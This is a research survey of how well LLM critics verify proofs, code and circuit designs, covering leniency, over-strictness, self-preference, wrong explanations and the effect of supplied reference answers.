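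Critics can be too generous with partial credit as well as with verdicts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing each error so that the solution would lose a set number of its seven points. Two human graders scored the resulting 48 solutions and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. Critics were given the correct solution and the marking scheme, but on a single reading Kimi K2.5 still graded an average of 2.2 points too high, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the exception, grading an average of 0.7 points too low.

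### Over-strictness

In AdvancedMathBench, GPT-5.5 missed far fewer errors than Intern-S2-Preview-35B but rejected more valid proofs, 95 compared with 17. Kong and colleagues judged that 94 of the 95 were rejected because GPT-5.5 was too strict, treating conventional omissions, harmless notation choices or equivalent formulations as serious errors.

Some of those 94 rejections would have been correct under the stricter labelling rule in the olympiad test. Users can make the standard clearer by telling the critic which omissions to tolerate. For example, *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, instructs its critic to allow trivial omissions that are common in published papers.

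Instructions can also make a critic reject too much. Naik and colleagues tried three prompts, and the one requiring the strictest step-by-step check made models reject many valid proofs. It cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% at the high reasoning setting. The researchers suggest that a critic checking one step at a time may object to something the proof resolves elsewhere. With the same prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but this would also be true of a critic that rejected nearly every proof.

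One critic can be too strict in one subject and too lenient in another. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored complex analysis proofs about 0.15 below the experts on the 0-to-1 scale. The researchers think the critics penalised proofs for omitting routine steps that a specialist would leave out. In combinatorics, critics were mainly too lenient. Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 above the experts, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 above. A critic's average error rates may therefore mislead someone who works in a single field.

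AI reviewers' mathematical objections to published research are often wrong too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026) tested AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, none with planted errors. A panel judged 30% of the frontier systems' mathematical objections clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their general objections. These percentages are shares of objections, so they don't measure how many sound papers a reviewer would have rejected. The systems with the fewest false objections overall raised almost no mathematical objections.

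### A critic that refuted 181 of 195 correct answers

A high rejection rate can mean that a critic is too strict or that the solutions are bad. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, September 2026) describes a case where the cause is unclear at first. A small solver, Qwen2.5-7B trained on geometry, wrote 16 solutions to each problem. For each of 195 problems that the solver had answered correctly at least once, the researchers chose one solution with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 judged each solution separately, without knowing whether the answer was correct.

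| GPT-5.4's verdict | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 12 | 0 |
| Refuted | 181 | 195 |
| Uncertain | 2 | 0 |

Most of the 181 solutions were probably flawed. The solver was weak, and only about 24% of its attempts on the full set of 441 problems reached the correct answer. With 16 tries, a model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The critic usually objected to something specific, either an invented geometric relation or a theorem whose conditions did not hold. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked, and a second model agreed with 33 of 34.

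But only eight of the verdicts that people checked were refutations. If a quarter of the critic's refutations were wrong, eight chosen at random would still all be right about one time in ten. Yue and Qu also estimate that about 12% of refutations, or about 45 of the 376, concern details of the diagram that the written problem doesn't settle, which could make the critic reject sound reasoning. If all 45 were mistakes and all involved solutions with correct answers, the refutations of 136 of those 195 solutions (70%) would still stand.

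The audit therefore gives strong evidence that a weak solver's correct answers can rest on bad reasoning, but it can't establish how often the critic accepts valid solutions. Measuring that would require a set of solutions already known to be valid. A critic that rejected almost everything without checking it would have produced nearly the same table. The 93% refutation rate also can't be assumed to hold for stronger solvers. In the Durham physics study, only 24 of the 154 correct answers from frontier models came with a reasoning error.

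### Which errors escape

Kong and colleagues sorted the flawed proofs that two critics had accepted by the kind of error they contained:

| Kind of error | Missed by GPT-5.5 | Missed by Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims, miscalculations | 74 | 152 |
| Structure: incomplete arguments, wrong references to earlier steps | 25 | 59 |
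| Strategy: misreading the problem or proving the wrong thing | 11 | 34 |
| Assumptions: unsupported premises, misapplied theorems | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **112** | **251** |

Reasoning errors make up 66% of GPT-5.5's misses, but this may be because they are the most common kind of error, not the hardest to catch. For example, if the test had contained 300 proofs with reasoning errors and 40 with structural errors, GPT-5.5 would have missed 25% of the reasoning errors and 63% of the structural ones, despite missing three times as many reasoning errors. Calculating a miss rate for each kind of error requires the number of proofs with that error, including those the critic caught.

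Comparing the two critics within a row is safer because they judged the same proofs. GPT-5.5 missed about half as many reasoning errors as the smaller model and fewer than half as many structural errors, so it had an advantage on both kinds.

Kong and colleagues conclude that critics struggle with errors that require them to examine the argument as a whole. Their counts only partly support this, because the largest category mixes circular arguments, which may span a whole proof, with miscalculations, which occur in a single line. *MAMath-Bench* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it inserted known flaws into solutions and measured how often systems detected each kind. Several systems caught nearly all the wrong steps and repeated steps. Even powerful systems did only moderately well on missing steps, and most caught almost none of the pairs of swapped steps. No system caught more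 than about a third of the redundant steps, but those misses matter less because a redundant step can be harmless.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten research papers and also found that all the systems it tested struggled with omissions. Critics miss naturally occurring omissions too. Pandit and colleagues describe two incomplete olympiad solutions that Seed-OSS-36B accepted. One stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the other divided a problem into cases but ignored one of them.

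A critic can find a false statement by checking each sentence of a proof, but to find a missing case it has to work out what the proof should have contained. Naik and colleagues observed critics filling gaps themselves. Such critics may work out the missing case and still fail to report that the proof omits it.

### Critics judging their own solutions

Many systems have a model check its own work, so it matters whether critics tend to miss their own mistakes. In the olympiad test, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Its catch rate was lowest on its own errors, which looks like self-preference. But GPT-5 also had its lowest catch rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, so those errors may have been hard for any critic to catch. All three models that served as both solver and critic, including Claude Sonnet 4, had their highest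 catch rate on Claude Sonnet 4's errors.

After adjusting for the experts' scores and each critic's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found that critics scored proofs from their own model family between 0.014 lower and 0.033 higher on the 0-to-1 scale. Gemini had the largest increase. The researchers call these self-preference effects negligible, which is reasonable for scores overall. But experts had passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, so a bias that affected only the flawed ones would barely change the average.

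*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a bias of this kind in a different task, checking answers to questions about medical images. Models accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, whether the answers were correct or incorrect, but on average the preference was stronger for incorrect ones. Short answers about images are very different from proofs, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the result is a good reason to measure self-preference on flawed proofs alone.

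### Results for newer models

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.5, did about as well as its predecessor in a small test of research proofs. *SnapJudge* (October 2026) used it to rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 in 17 proofs from withdrawn conference submissions in which reviewers had found a flaw, and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. Its average rating was 5 or more for 12 of the flawed proofs and two of the correct ones. With 5 as the cut-off, it would have a catch rate of 71% and a valid-acceptance rate of 85%. Each flawed proof counts for about six percentage points, so the true rates could be considerably different.

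The prompt told the model that every published proof has some defects and asked how much work it would take to make this one correct, instead of asking whether it had a defect. That wording may reduce over-strictness, because a proof missing a routine detail should then get a low score for work needed instead of a rejection.

GPT-5.4, also newer than the critics in the olympiad test, did better on easier material. *FaithSieve* (August 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 correctly judged 88.3% of 350 olympiad proofs and 87.0% of 200 university proofs. The much older GPT-4o wrote all the proofs, and Pandit and colleagues found that a weaker solver's errors are easier to catch, so GPT-5.4 would probably do worse on proofs from a current model.

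In October 2026, *VerifierBench* tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. Astra came first of 19 models, with a score equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 81. This score doesn't measure how well Astra judges proofs, but the results are relevant to over-strictness. All 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, wrote checks that were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. Each model's checks accepted at most 70.2% of the good work and rejected at least 79.2% of the bad work. Claude Opus 4.8 had been very lenient when judging proofs, so its leniency doesn't carry over to every task.

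### How many accepted proofs are flawed

Someone who uses a critic to screen proofs needs to know how many of the accepted ones are flawed. Suppose 100 proofs reach GPT-5.5, 30 of them are valid, and it performs as it did in AdvancedMathBench:

> Valid proofs accepted: 30 × 0.789 = 23.7
>
> Flawed proofs accepted: 70 × (1 − 0.733) = 18.7
>
> Flawed share of accepted proofs: 18.7 ÷ (23.7 + 18.7) = 44%

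The critic correctly judges roughly three-quarters of valid proofs and three-quarters of flawed ones, but nearly half of the proofs it accepts are flawed because so many of the proofs it receives are flawed. If it accepted every valid proof but caught no more of the flawed ones, 38% of accepted proofs would still be flawed. To lower that share to 10% while accepting valid proofs at the current rate, it would need to reject about 96% of flawed proofs.

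A better solver makes a critic's acceptances more reliable but its rejections less so. If 80 of the 100 proofs are valid, only 8% of those GPT-5.5 accepts will be flawed. But it will reject about 17 valid proofs and 15 flawed ones, so more than half of its rejections will be wrong. As solvers improve, rejections of valid proofs therefore make up a larger share of a critic's mistakes, even if the rates at which it accepts flawed proofs and rejects valid ones stay the same.

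Some working systems do much better than the 44% in the first example. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used three inexpensive open models to judge 1,000 olympiad proofs, giving them a correct proof and a grading rubric for each problem. When all three had to pass a proof, 85.5% of the accepted proofs were valid. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that also requires repeated checks to agree, and an independent jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs the system accepted. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level computer science, an author reviewed ten proofs that had passed a check by GPT-5.5 and found all ten correct. These systems ran several checks on each proof, and Grayzel's models also had a correct proof for comparison. The results also depend on how many of the incoming proofs were valid.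 With a weaker solver, a larger share of the proofs that passed the same checks would be flawed.

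## Right verdicts with wrong explanations

A catch rate counts every flawed solution a critic rejects, whatever reason the critic gives. The 73.3% of flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected in AdvancedMathBench therefore include some that it rejected for reasons the experts would not accept. This matters when a mathematician needs to find the mistake or a solver will use the critique to revise its work, but it may not matter when someone only wants to discard bad proofs.

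### How a critique can fail

This invented solution contains one error:

> **Problem.** Find every real number x for which x² = 3x.
>
> **Step 1.** The equation can be written as x × x = 3 × x.
>
> **Step 2.** Dividing both sides by x gives x = 3.
>
> **Step 3.** Both sides equal 9 when x = 3, so the only solution is x = 3.

Step 2 is wrong because dividing by x is allowed only when x is not 0, and 0 is also a solution. A good critique would reject the solution, name step 2 and point out the lost solution. The critiques below all fail in some way:

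| Failure | Critique | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Missed error | "Valid. I tried 1, 2, 3 and 4, and only 3 works." | Wrong |
| Endorsement that only restates the solution | "Valid. The solution correctly divides by x, obtains 3 and confirms it by substitution." | Wrong |
| Inconsistent conclusion | "Step 2 loses the solution x = 0. The solution is valid." | Wrong |
| Invented error | "Flawed. Step 3 is wrong because 3² is 6." | Right |
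| Faulty root-cause analysis, wrong reason | "Flawed. Step 2 divides by x, which is not allowed if x is negative." | Right |
| Faulty root-cause analysis, wrong location | "Flawed. Step 1 loses the solution x = 0." | Right |

A test that scores only verdicts gives full marks to the last three critiques, although each would send a student to the wrong place or leave them with a false rule. When the solution is valid, however, a critique that invents an error gets the verdict wrong, while one that endorses the solution by only restating it gets the verdict right without checking anything.

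Earlier classifications don't separate all these failures. For *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators listed twelve failure modes in model-written critiques, covering tasks from translation to mathematics and code. When models critiqued a single answer, they most often overlooked errors or failed to suggest useful fixes. The list has one class for calling correct content wrong and another for critiques that contain errors of their own. A critique that misidentifies an error's root cause would fall into the second class, along with critiques that make any other false statement. No class covers a verdict that contradicts the analysis.

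*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a collection of 1,236 long model-written solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Its eight groups and 23 types of error describe mistakes in the solutions rather than mistakes by the critics. Most critics were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors.

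DeltaBench gives a rough idea of how often critics pointed to the wrong place. GPT-4-turbo, the best critic in the test, found 57% of the faulty sections on average, but annotators had marked only 37% of the sections it flagged as wrong. The other flags could be invented errors, real errors reported in the wrong section, or mistakes the annotators missed. All the critics tested are now old, so the figures are of little use for judging current ones.

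*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) counts inconsistent conclusions in the reasoning of models that look for security flaws in code. Three judge models labelled errors in 3,000 records of this reasoning, using eight classes of error. About 7% of the roughly 41,000 labels were "verdict inconsistency", but one judge used that label 152 times, another 422 and the third 2,205. The total is a poor estimate of how often the failure occurs because the judges differed so much.

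The evidence that trained critics identify the wrong root cause or reach inconsistent conclusions consists of individual cases, not counts. For example, *REFINER* (2023) trained a critic to help a second model write equations. The critic sometimes gave incomplete or partly wrong feedback when an equation contained several mistakes, but the paper's analysis does not report how often this happened.

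### Scoring explanations on university proofs

The best measurement for advanced mathematics comes from Kong and colleagues, who scored the critics in AdvancedMathBench a second time, taking the critics' explanations into account. They used gpt-oss-120b as a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the issues stated in a critique are real and support its verdict. It counted an issue as matching the experts' analysis only if the critic identified the same step, gave essentially the same reason, and made a claim supported by the text of the proof.

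Critiques of flawed proofs could receive four levels of credit:

| Credit | Quality of the critique |
|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the first fatal error and every smaller error before it, with no significant false complaint |
| 0.75 | Finds the first fatal error but overlooks smaller ones or adds a few false complaints |
| 0.5 | Rejects the proof but misses the first fatal error, or adds many false complaints |
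| 0 | Accepts the proof |

One proof in the collection is meant to show that the circle has the smallest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. Its reasoning is that a curve with the smallest perimeter must have constant curvature and is therefore a circle. The experts marked a fatal error in step 9 because the proof never shows that a smallest perimeter exists. They also marked a recoverable error in step 5, which mixes up two sign conventions. A critic would receive full credit for finding both errors, 0.75 for finding only the fatal one, and 0.5 for finding only the sign error, even though the sign error is not the reason the proof fails.

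Under the meta-verifier's instructions, a proof counts as correct only if the experts recorded no errors of either kind. A proof with only small, fixable errors, such as the earlier one about n³ − n, therefore counts as flawed.

The table shows how the critics' scores on flawed proofs changed. The last column is the second score divided by the first, which gives the average credit for each correct rejection.

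| Critic | Catch rate, verdict only | Score with explanation | Credit per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 73.3 | 55.1 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 0.78 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.2 | 43.0 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 38.7 | 30.7 | 0.79 |
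| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 0.92 |

Scores across all the critics fell by an average of 12.3 points on flawed proofs and 9.0 points in balanced F1. GPT-5.5 lost 18.2 points on flawed proofs, enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to overtake it in balanced F1, by 65.1 to 64.9.

The share of GPT-5.5's correct rejections that had the wrong explanation (the 0.5 class) could be anywhere from almost zero to almost one half. Because critiques could receive partial credit, an average of 0.75 does not mean that a quarter of them had the wrong explanation. Nearly every critique could have found the fatal error but overlooked something smaller, or half could have been perfect while the other half missed the fatal error entirely. Publishing the number of critiques at each level would show the actual share.

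The scoring can also hide bad explanations. A critic that rejected every flawed proof for a nonsensical reason would still score 50, because it would receive half credit each time.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest catch rate but kept the most credit per rejection. At least 69% of its correct rejections must have received full credit, and at most about 15% can have been in the 0.5 class. This doesn't necessarily make it better at diagnosis, because it rejected few proofs, and those may have had unusually clear errors. A stricter critic also has more opportunities to add complaints that the experts don't share.

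Mistakes by the meta-verifier probably account for little of the drop, given its 96.7% agreement with human graders, but it could consult the experts' labels. To see how much such help matters, Lan and colleagues measured the correlation between GPT-4-turbo's scores for critiques and human scores, with 100 as perfect agreement. It was 66 when GPT-4-turbo could consult a human-checked critique and 47 when it could not. A meta-verifier in everyday use would probably be less reliable because it would have no expert analysis to consult. Developers can also use a meta-verifier's scores to reward sound explanations during training.

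### Better explanations in hardware code review

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reports much more accurate explanations from a November 2026 test of 12 models. The test used 114 pairs of circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. Each pair contained a correct design and a buggy one for the same specification, and simulation confirmed which was which. The models reviewed each design separately and correctly rejected buggy designs 1,309 times. In 94% of those rejections, the explanation named the real defect. Of the other explanations, 50 made a specific but false claim, 23 were too vague to identify a defect, and two remained unresolved.

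GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the explanations, with Gemini 3.1 Pro settling disagreements. The graders had the correct design and the output of the failed simulation, which showed what a good explanation should mention. Both main graders favoured explanations from their own model family, by up to nine percentage points in Claude's case. A person then checked all 50 explanations labelled as false claims and confirmed the label for 48.

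The 94% is not directly comparable with the proof scores because it is a share of explanations, while Kong and colleagues report average credit. The hardware graders also accepted explanations that identified only part of the defect, and they counted a claim as false only if the critic had missed the real defect. Under the proof rules, either an omission or an extra complaint could reduce the score. The tasks also differed: the circuit designs were only 6 to 134 lines long, and a simulator could show exactly where each buggy one misbehaved. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the material without applying the same marking rules to both tasks.

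Even in this easier setting, weak critics often reached the right verdict without the right explanation. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy designs but named the real defect in only 41%. GPT-4.1 rejected 98% of the buggy designs but also 59% of the correct ones, so some of its correct rejections may have been luck. Nine of its 112 correct rejections rested on false technical claims.

In one case, the specification required a circuit to reset only when its clock ticked, but the buggy design could reset at any time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the design, but they objected to a construct that the language allows and didn't mention the reset. An engineer who followed either critique would have rewritten a harmless line and left the bug in place.

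### Accepting the solver's framing

There is evidence for several causes of bad critiques besides false diagnoses based on a wrong reference answer. One possible cause is that the critic accepts the solver's framing of the problem and checks only whether the solution is consistent with it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined this in debates about programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged the answer. The researchers used hidden tests for the programs and fixed solutions to the puzzles to determine which answers were correct. They then had Claude Opus read transcripts and classify how the critics had reached their verdicts.

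In 85% to 100% of the reviewed transcripts where a critic wrongly endorsed an answer, the critic adopted the proposer's framing. In a logic puzzle, for example, it might assume the proposer's rule was right and check only that the answer followed it. In 95% to 100% of the transcripts where a critic reached a correct verdict, it worked through the problem itself.

The causal explanation for these measured frequencies remains a conjecture. A critic that misses an error has, almost by definition, accepted something the solver said. Claude Opus also used different questions for correct and incorrect verdicts, so its classifications were not blind to which critics had failed. No person checked those classifications, and Elasky and colleagues warn that the absolute rates are uncertain. A stronger test would compare how often critics catch the same error with and without the solver's framing.

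Two examples from a small mathematics pilot by the same team fit this explanation. In a problem about giving candies to 25 students, the proposer chose a worst case and arrived at 300. The critic, Qwen3.5-122B, called the derivation sound and confirmed the arithmetic, but 300 was not the official answer. The critic had checked the calculation but not the proposer's interpretation of the problem.

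In the other example, the proposer found the maximum of an expression by assuming that a particular sequence was optimal. The critic accepted this assumption and went on to the arithmetic. The final answer was correct, so grading by the answer alone would count the critic's endorsement as a success, even though the critic never verified the assumption the argument depended on. The small critics that Naik and colleagues saw copying faulty olympiad arguments may have failed in the same way.

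### Retracing a step wrongly

A critic can also make a mistake when it works through the solution independently. On the programming problems, 3.0% to 10.7% of the critics' decisions were false objections, depending on the model. In 65% to 85% of the false objections that Claude Opus reviewed, the critic had followed the program's steps incorrectly and used the result to argue that the program was wrong.

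One correct program lowered a counter at the end of each pass through a loop. The critic left this operation out of its trace and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same trace.

False objections were much rarer on the logic puzzles, at 0.8% to 1.7% of decisions. In one case, the critic worked out the correct row of coloured cells, identical to the proposer's, but misread a 6 in the proposer's row as a 7. It maintained its objection even after the proposer quoted the row again. Elasky and colleagues suggest that false objections are rarer on puzzles because each puzzle comes with several worked examples, which make an invented fault hard to defend. A false account of what a program does can look convincing to anyone who doesn't run it.

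These frequencies also come from one model's unchecked classifications. The examples are more reliable because a reader can compare the critic's trace with the program line by line. The same mistake may cause many false objections to proofs, but that is still a guess. A critic must follow a long chain of steps in a written proof, as in a program, but there is usually nothing to run that would expose a bad trace.

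### Giving the verdict before the analysis

The best experimental evidence concerns critics that must state a verdict before explaining it. In the hardware test, Mahmud normally asked for the verdict first, and in 15 responses the critic then analysed the design and reached the opposite conclusion. In one of them, the specification called for a circuit that outputs 1 when its two inputs match. Gemma 4 declared the design correct, then worked out that it did the reverse and called it buggy. When Mahmud asked for the reasoning first, the critics judged all 15 designs correctly.

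The new prompt also told the critics to trace the design step by step. To separate the two changes, Mahmud tested them individually on three models that had benefited from the combination:

| Model | Verdict first | Verdict first, with tracing | Reason first | Reason first, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 67.1% | 77.6% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.9% | 68.9% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
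| Gemma 4 31B | 78.9% | 80.7% | 85.1% | 90.4% |

Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of eight percentage points, even without the instruction to trace the design. That instruction alone made the responses about three times as long but did not raise average accuracy. One would expect this if the models rarely revised a verdict they had already written.

The gain came from accepting more correct designs, and two of the models became worse at catching bugs. With both changes, GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 19% of correct designs, down from 59%, but it missed 8.8% of bugs, up from 1.8%. GPT-4.1 mini missed 14.0% of bugs, up from 2.6%.

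Scores changed little for most models that already reasoned at length. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 97.4% with either prompt. The order of the response also probably doesn't explain the drop in AdvancedMathBench, because the prompt there asked for a detailed assessment before the list of errors. A critic could still settle on a verdict early in its reasoning and then look for arguments to support it, but that is conjecture. Testing it would require changing the critic's reasoning partway through and checking whether the verdict changed.

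### When a solver acts on a bad critique

A wrong explanation can do direct harm when a solver uses it to revise its answer. Tanveer (2026) measured this in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, using 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right. A critic then accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the correct answer. If the critic rejected a solution, Gemini received the critique and had one chance to revise.

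| Critic | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (same as solver) | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

When the solver reviewed its own work, it caught the most errors but repaired fewer answers than gpt-oss-20b did. The difference between their final scores could be due to chance, because each critic changed only a few answers.

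In one of the three spoiled answers, the solver had correctly counted 17 circles. The critic objected that the solution wrongly assumed that 17 sets of three points always give 17 different circles. It cited the nine-point circle, which passes through nine special points of any triangle, to argue that the true number was smaller. The solver accepted this confident but false argument and changed its answer to 7. In another problem, the same critic gave a formula for placing bishops on a chessboard without justifying it, and the formula produced 42 instead of the correct answer, 38.

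Llama-3.1-8B failed in the opposite way. It approved an answer of 6 to a problem whose correct answer was 133, and its critique mostly just repeated the solver's steps and called them correct. Tanveer chose these examples because they were clear, so they can't show how common each failure was.

The solver limited the damage by keeping its original answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. After the other three, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. If it had done so all 18 times, it would have finished with 43 correct answers instead of 58, fewer than the 52 it had before any review. A bad critic can therefore spoil few answers and seem safe if the solver keeps its original answer after most false rejections.

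The setup may have encouraged false objections. To stay within a usage limit, Tanveer gave all three critics only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they could not see the beginning of a long one. Even so, gpt-oss-20b rejected only one correct answer, though 16% of its reviews were cut off and counted as acceptances.

Correct rejections also often failed to produce correct answers. When the solver correctly rejected its own work, which happened 41 times, it repaired nine answers, left nine unchanged and replaced 23 with different wrong answers. Tanveer didn't grade the explanations, so it is unclear how many of these failures came from a wrong diagnosis and how many from the solver failing to use a correct one.

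The earlier experiments by Lan and colleagues suggest that successful revision depends heavily on the quality of the critique. On mathematics and coding tasks, models revised their answers correctly 43.7% of the time with human-checked critiques, 14.4% with no critique, and 13.0% with their own critiques. The people and models that prepared the human-checked critiques had access to the correct answers, so those critiques may have included information the revising models couldn't have found themselves.

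In the *REFINER* experiments, a solver trained with a critic whose feedback was more than 75% noise learned to ignore the critic. This protects the solver from bad advice but also prevents it from benefiting from good advice.

### When a judge relies on the critique

Wrong details can also weaken a critique whose main point is correct. In one debate, a program printed 4 instead of 1 for the input 0. The critic identified this input as a problem but claimed the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, accepted the program, wrongly claiming that it had a special rule for the input 0. The critic's error may not have caused the judge's, but a judge that had traced the program's execution would have found both the bug and the critic's mistake.

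This judge did less checking of its own when it had a critique to read. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Its verdicts were not significantly better with a critic than with only the proposer's defence of its answer. Adding a critic also did not help Qwen3-4B, the other judge that checked less when it had a critique.

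The remaining three judges did their own checking in at least 91% of reviewed cases when they had a critique, and their F1 scores rose by 7 to 16 points. Their critics were also better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the gains can't be attributed to careful checking alone. Five pairs of models are too few to separate the effect of a better critic from that of a more careful judge.

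## How a supplied answer changes the critic's judgement

Several of the critics and graders described so far were given a reference answer, a correct proof or a marking scheme to compare a solution with. These can make judging easier, but they can also let a critic reach a verdict without reading the argument. For example, a critic that knows a 4 by 6 rectangle has an area of 24 can reject an answer of 20 without noticing that the solver used the perimeter formula. The same formula gives the right number, 18, for a 3 by 6 rectangle, so a critic that relies on the answer will accept that solution.

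Yeadon and colleagues designed their physics study to measure how much of a critic's apparent skill comes from comparing answers.

### Eight critics with and without the answer

The 237 solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam included 130 valid ones, 83 with an error and a wrong final answer, and 24 with an error but a correct final answer. Eight critics judged them under four main conditions:

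| Condition | What the critic received |
|---|---|
| Blind | The problem and the numbered solution |
| Unverified answer | The same, plus the reference answer, described as possibly wrong |
| Certified answer | The same, plus the reference answer, described as known to be correct |
| Answer revealed later | Its own blind verdict, then the certified answer and a chance to revise |

The answers in these four conditions were genuine, and the team had corrected the faulty ones it found. When critics received a certified answer, the prompt also included a reminder that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

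Without an answer, the critics varied widely:

| Critic | Catch rate | Valid-acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 52.8% |
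| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 52.5% |

Half of the critic models scored within ten points of chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught the highest share of errors only because it rejected nearly everything. Kimi K3's reasoning was limited to save money, so its score may understate its ability.

The critics' average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% without a supplied answer to 71.2% with an unverified answer and 79.6% with a certified one. They caught more flawed solutions and accepted more valid ones. Exact localisation rose by fewer percentage points. Critics found the first false step in 26.1% of flawed solutions without an answer and still only 37.9% with a certified one.

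A simple rule puts the 79.6% in perspective. Suppose a program rejects a solution whenever its final answer differs from the reference answer and accepts it otherwise:

> Catch rate: 83 ÷ 107 = 77.6%
>
> Valid-acceptance rate: 130 ÷ 130 = 100%
>
> Balanced accuracy: (77.6 + 100) ÷ 2 = 88.8%

This rule scores higher than both the best blind critic and the average critic given a certified answer, although it doesn't use the reasoning. It can't locate an error, and it misses all 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

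### Where the improvement came from

On the 83 solutions with wrong answers, giving the critics a certified answer raised their average catch rate by 29.9 percentage points. Each of the eight critics then caught between 85.5% and 98.8% of them. Qwen3-32B, which had been close to chance without the certified answer, caught 96.2%, almost as many as Claude Fable 5. A weak critic can do this well if it only has to notice that two answers differ.

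On the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, the average catch rate fell by 8.3 points when critics were given the answer. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so supplying the answer may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Six critics caught fewer of these solutions, one caught the same number and one caught slightly more.

One of the 24 solutions concerned the effect of a mute on a violin. The question asked whether the last of three listed quantities would go up or down. The solver said "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the last quantity was a resonance frequency. The frequency also goes down, because the mute adds mass, so the answer was right even though the argument was about the wrong quantity. A critic that only compares the solver's answer with the supplied one cannot detect this error.

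If solutions with wrong answers are excluded, the critics' task is to separate the 130 valid solutions from the 24 flawed ones with correct answers. Their balanced accuracy was 58.6% blind and 59.7% with a certified answer. The certified answer mostly made critics more willing to accept any solution that agreed with it, so they accepted more of the valid solutions but also more of the flawed ones.

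The same pattern appeared when critics received the answer after giving a blind verdict. They reversed 93.8% of their acceptances of solutions with wrong answers, but only 18.0% of their acceptances of flawed solutions with correct answers. They also withdrew some correct rejections. Compared with a control in which critics were asked again without the answer, receiving it increased withdrawals of rejections by 41.4 points on valid solutions and by 18.9 points on flawed solutions with correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly selective about which rejections it withdrew, but Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B withdrew correct rejections at about the same rate as mistaken ones.

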